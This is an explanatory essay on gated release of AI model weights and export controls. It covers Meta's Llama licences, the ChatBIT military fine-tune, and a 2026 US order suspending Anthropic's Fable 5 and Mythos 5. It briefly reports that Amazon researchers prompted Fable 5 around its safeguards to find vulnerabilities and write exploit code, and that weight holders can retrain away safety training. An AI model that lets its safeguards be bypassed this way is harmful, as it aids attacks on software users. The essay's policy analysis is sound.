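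The restriction closest to a citizenship check applies to the European Union. From Llama 3.2 onwards, Meta does not license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. For use at work, the rule depends on the employer. An American company's engineer in Paris may use the models at the office but not for a private project at home, while a French company's engineer may not use them at work even on a trip to New York. People in the EU may still use products that other companies have built on the models.

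On Hugging Face, a developer who has gated a model can also refuse users whose internet address appears to be in the EU. A test page by a Hugging Face employee, CharlieBoyer's *gated*, combines this setting with the Llama 4 licence, which suggests that Llama was one of the reasons for building it. But the address check and the licence exclude different people. An American company's engineer in Paris has a licence but would fail the check, while a French company's engineer in New York has no licence but would pass. MIT had a similar problem when it used computer names to guess who was in the United States.

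### Copies that need no form

People can get Llama without filling in the form because the licence lets anyone who has a model redistribute it, with or without changes. They must include a copy of the licence and a short copyright notice, and label products that use the model "Built with Llama". If they use Llama to train another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". Meta's FAQ describes a developer who builds an online library of downloadable models that includes Llama 3.2. The developer must add a notice file, but the FAQ does not mention collecting anyone's name or date of birth.

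Unsloth, a company that prepares AI models to run on ordinary hardware, has published many ungated copies of Llama. When a forum user complained in 2024 about waiting for approval, the first reply suggested finding an ungated copy, such as one of Unsloth's. People could give this advice openly because Meta has agreed in advance to let others post properly labelled copies of Llama on open pages. Netscape, by contrast, expected to ask for the removal of mirrors of its browser.

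This makes it unlikely that Meta mainly wants to keep the weights from people it has not approved. The form gives Meta a list of the people who requested the weights from it directly, and makes sure they have seen the terms. People who get the model elsewhere should still receive the licence with it, so people Meta has no record of can also learn the terms. There seems to be no study of how many Llama users never filled in a form, or how many of those who did kept to the terms.

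### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known breach of the terms became public in November 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters report, described a paper by six Chinese researchers who had fine-tuned a Llama model on military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. Researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 for electronic warfare work, and another paper described Llama's use in police intelligence work.

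Accounts differ on which Llama the ChatBIT team used. Pomfret and Pang say it was Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) calls it simply Llama 13B. If it was the original, the researchers could have taken it from the leaked files without applying to Meta. If it was Llama 2, one of them may have clicked to accept the ban on military use, or they may have used someone else's copy.

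Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese military "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could do little else, because it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, and it would have had a hard time enforcing a contract against a Chinese military institute. The breach became known because the researchers published their work, and it would probably have gone unnoticed if they hadn't.

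ChatBIT may not have been very useful. The researchers trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pineau had a reason to play down the model, but Reuters could not confirm its abilities, and the paper did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Even so, a Chinese military institute was able to get the weights and adapt them.

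The terms are a stronger deterrent to companies that have something to lose. A large American business that broke them would be easy to find and sue, and its lawyers would probably stop it from breaking them in the first place. In the 1990s, law-abiding companies abroad had a similar reason to wait for the edition of PGP scanned in Norway.

### Weights on offer in late 2026

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, through hosted access only. It returned to downloadable weights on 10 August with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) and Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) both give the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may accept it, wherever they live and however many users they have, and it does not ban military use. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon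 Willison welcomed the change from "the janky Llama licenses of old".

Meta was more cautious with the much larger Muse Spark Open, which followed on 15 October. The new licence, described in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), lets developers adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. A company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta again forbids military and critical infrastructure uses.

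A threshold of $20 million affects many more companies than one of 700 million users, but it applies only to those that sell the model as a service. These companies advertise their services, so Meta can easily identify them. The contract probably gives Meta the most leverage over this group.

The weights seem easier to get than Llama's were. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) directs readers to Hugging Face and three cloud services and mentions no application for access. Unsloth also offers its own converted version, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, under Meta's licence. Hardware may deter more people than paperwork does. To run the model at home, Meta linked two high-end Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory, whereas almost any 1990s computer could run PGP.

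Meta also trained the model further to behave safely outside its own services. Unlike an access form, this training still offers protection after the weights are copied, but people who have the weights can retrain the model to weaken that protection. Meta has limited its more advanced Muse Wonder to hosted access. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons.

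The older gates are still in use. In August 2026, Meta's website still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4, and SAM 3 still required approval. Exoscale's *Deploy a Gated Model*, a guide from a cloud company, names Mistral Large and the image generator Stable Diffusion as other common examples of gated models. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, lets organisations with annual revenue below $1 million use its main models free, while larger ones may need a paid licence, according to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms. Commercial research requires registration.

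Many of the strongest downloadable models have no such gate. Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, have generally posted their weights for anyone to download. In the test results Meta published with Muse Spark Open, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test, compared with 76.4 for Meta's model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 also beat Meta's model on that test, though Meta's model came first on a test of using software tools. A programmer whom Meta turned away could therefore get a comparable model elsewhere, and a better one for coding.

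## The 2026 US order on foreign nationals and the dispute over the precedent

No American export rule required Meta's forms, but the US government has considered its own controls on model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, recommended that the government not yet restrict openly published weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

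### Export category 4E091

Six months later, Commerce restricted some weights, though not published ones. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned exports of advanced chips but also added a category for model weights, 4E091, to the EAR's list of controlled items. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including some produced outside the United States.

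A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published the weights. Under the rule, a company could need a licence to send those weights to one customer abroad, but not to post them publicly for anyone to download. BIS had treated encryption source code in much the same way since 2000. The distinction makes some sense, because an export licence achieves little once a file is public, but the rule did not limit what a developer could make public.

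The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. The EAR therefore no longer has a category for model weights, and 4E091 was never enforced.

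### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 Commerce used a different instrument, a letter to one company. On 9 June the AI developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

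The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

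The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor and said other public models could do the same. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official saw the company's response as part of the problem and blamed its "recklessness" for the controls.

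Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons: the order took effect immediately, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Neither reason mentions self-attestation, so it is unclear whether Anthropic considered asking users to declare their citizenship, as MIT had done in 1994. The word "reliable" suggests that a declaration would not have been enough. Anthropic could have added a tick-box quickly, but the order prohibited foreign nationals from using the models, including those who ticked the box falsely. Under the Commerce rule of 1996, by contrast, a distributor who took the listed precautions had complied even if some users lied.

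The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, whom the 1996 rule had not restricted. Lawyers call giving them controlled technology a "deemed export", and the law firm Steptoe explained that this was why nationality drove the shutdown. The French student in Boston who could download PGP under the 1996 rule could not have used Fable 5. An address check would not have identified the student as foreign, because it would have correctly shown a location in Boston.

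Many people also use Anthropic's models without visiting its website. Other companies connect the models to their own software, so an employee's request may reach Claude through a sales tool or a program for managing code. Greenberg Traurig warned that foreign employees and contractors might be using a controlled model indirectly. A form on Anthropic's site might have established the nationality of the person who opened the account, but not of everyone who later used the tool.

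These users also may not have been receiving an export at all. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had long taken the position that letting foreigners use commercial software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. Anthropic's customers never received the weights. Commerce may have had a legal theory that reconciled its order with this position, but Anthropic said the letter did not even detail the security concern.

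Anthropic could obey so quickly because it offered only hosted access. Its customers had no file to keep using or pass on, unlike the people who had downloaded Netscape's browser or LLaMA.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The filter applied to all users regardless of nationality, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

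### Identity checks on hosted models

Anthropic had already announced in April 2026 that some users would have to upload a passport, driving licence or similar document and take a live selfie, which the identity company Persona would process. In early June it added a clause to its privacy policy about verifying age or identity "in certain circumstances". Because of the timing, some people connected the clause with the order, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* traces the plan to earlier work on keeping out under-18s. An Anthropic engineer said that the checks affected only a small subset of users and were unrelated to the two models.

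Such a check is much harder to get around than the questions MIT and Netscape asked, but it would not have solved Anthropic's problem. As Gizmodo pointed out, driving licences in most states do not show citizenship, and foreigners living in the United States on a visa can get them. A US passport proves citizenship, but many Americans do not have one.

Anthropic chooses which organisations may use the riskiest abilities. It gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, and after 26 June it needed to coordinate with the government before restoring access to more of them. Such vetting takes time and suits a short list of organisations. It would be hard to extend to Fable 5, which Anthropic said had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

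### How the number of downloaders affects the risk of a leak

If each downloader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, as in the LLaMA example, then each has a 0.999 chance of not leaking it. The chance that none of *n* downloaders leaks it is therefore 0.999^*n*.

| Downloaders | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

The 0.1% is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real rate. But to have the same 90% chance of no leak with 10,000 downloaders as with 100, a developer would need to reduce each person's risk to about one in 95,000. A form that accepts whatever people type is very unlikely to achieve that. A developer who releases weights to the public should therefore expect them to leak, while one who gives them to a few dozen carefully chosen recipients has a reasonable chance of containing them.

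However, the number of approved recipients can understate how many people could leak the file. If a developer approves 100 companies and 100 employees at each can copy the file, 10,000 people could leak it. The same number of approvals can therefore carry very different risks, depending on how the companies handle the file.

The calculation also assumes that leaks are independent. In practice, many recipients might store the weights with the same cloud provider, and a thief who broke into it could take all their copies at once. For a given average risk, correlated leaks make it more likely that no copy leaks at all. If all 10,000 copies either leaked together or stayed secure together, the chance of no leak would be 99.9%. Real groups are far from that extreme, since an employee with a grudge can act alone.

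The risk per person is also likely to rise as the group grows, because a developer usually approves the most trustworthy applicants first, and an open form also attracts people who want the file to pass it on. The people who put Netscape's browser on foreign servers were not a random sample of its users. The table therefore probably understates the difference between a small vetted group and a mass release.

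Anthropic's partners could not have leaked the weights of Mythos 5, because they never had them. They could have shared a password, but Anthropic could then have cancelled the account. With a hosted model, the risk of a leak comes from people at the developer and its cloud providers who can copy the weights, and from anyone who can break into their systems.

### Arguments over the precedent

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of MIT's or Netscape's download gates with Meta's forms. Writers who apply the history of encryption to AI generally discuss export controls as a whole, so the arguments here come from comparing the gates directly.

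The case for expecting failure is that copying a file takes almost no effort, a single leak can supply everyone else, and people who are refused access can often use a foreign product. PGP, Netscape's browser and LLaMA all got out within days or weeks. A gate on model weights depends on the same kind of promise from the same kind of downloader, and only their size makes weights harder to copy than other files.

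One reply is that far fewer organisations can produce the file. Philip Zimmermann could write PGP largely by himself, while a leading AI model takes a company with a lot of money and computing power. A government can therefore deal directly with the few developers under its authority, as Commerce did with Anthropic. This helps only if all the important developers are under that authority. Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are not, and they generally publish their weights. When Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and could also write code to exploit one of them.

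The reply is stronger for abilities that no published model has. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and said the Amazon technique had not unlocked anything at that level. Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos 5 sound powerful and the incident sound minor. If both statements were true, foreigners who lost Fable 5 could have used another model to do what the Amazon researchers did, but they had no substitute for Mythos 5. Foreigners who couldn't download PGP from MIT did have a substitute, because older versions were already on servers across Europe.

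Hardware costs are another difference from the 1990s, though they vary greatly between models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, which alone need about 408 gigabytes of memory when compressed to four bits each. At the same compression, the 27-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 would need about 13.5 gigabytes, and in November 2026 Willison wrote about running that version on a laptop. Hardware is therefore a real obstacle to running the largest models at home, but not for someone who can make do with a smaller one.

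It is less of an obstacle for a company or a foreign military, which can rent a server. The November 2026 rule restricts only large rentals of this kind. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese company to train a large model abroad, but someone with leaked weights could run them on far fewer chips. Eight H100s have enough memory for a compressed copy of Muse Spark Open.

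A leaked model loses value as better ones appear. Few people would now go to any trouble to get the LLaMA weights that leaked in March 2023, because Meta and others give away better models. Encryption ages more slowly, since a 128-bit key from 1996 is still far too long to find by trying every possibility. Because models age quickly, a developer might need to contain one for only a year or so. If the 0.1% in the leak calculation is each downloader's annual risk, the chance that none of 100 downloaders leaks the model is 90% over one year and 61% over five.

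But an old model can still do everything it could do when it was new. If it can find a software flaw, it can keep finding it until someone patches it, and many organisations are slow to install patches. Chinese military researchers also considered an early Llama model good enough to build on. Age makes a leaked model less attractive to a business that wants the best product, but it gives less protection against someone who needs only a particular ability.

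Delay was also the official aim of the encryption controls. A few leaks did not defeat that aim, because intelligence agencies could still read most foreign traffic if only a small minority had strong encryption. In June 2026 the government was worried about cyberattacks, in which a few skilled people can do a great deal of damage. Those people are also the most likely to lie on a form or find a mirror site. A self-attestation gate on the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would therefore be less useful than Netscape's was, even if it kept out the same proportion of foreigners.

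Gates can also help with record-keeping, though hosted access is much better for this. Netscape's log and Meta's list of applicants cover only the people who used the gate, and don't record what those people did afterwards. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which lets it look for misuse in the requests and close the accounts responsible.

The 1990s gates were perhaps best at giving distributors legal protection. Netscape had written permission, and after 1996 any distributor could follow a published rule. Meta's terms likewise let it disown the Chinese military's use of Llama. Anthropic had no comparable standard to follow in June 2026. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules. With a rule like the one from 1996, Anthropic would at least have known whether a declaration of citizenship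 was enough to keep Fable 5 available to Americans.
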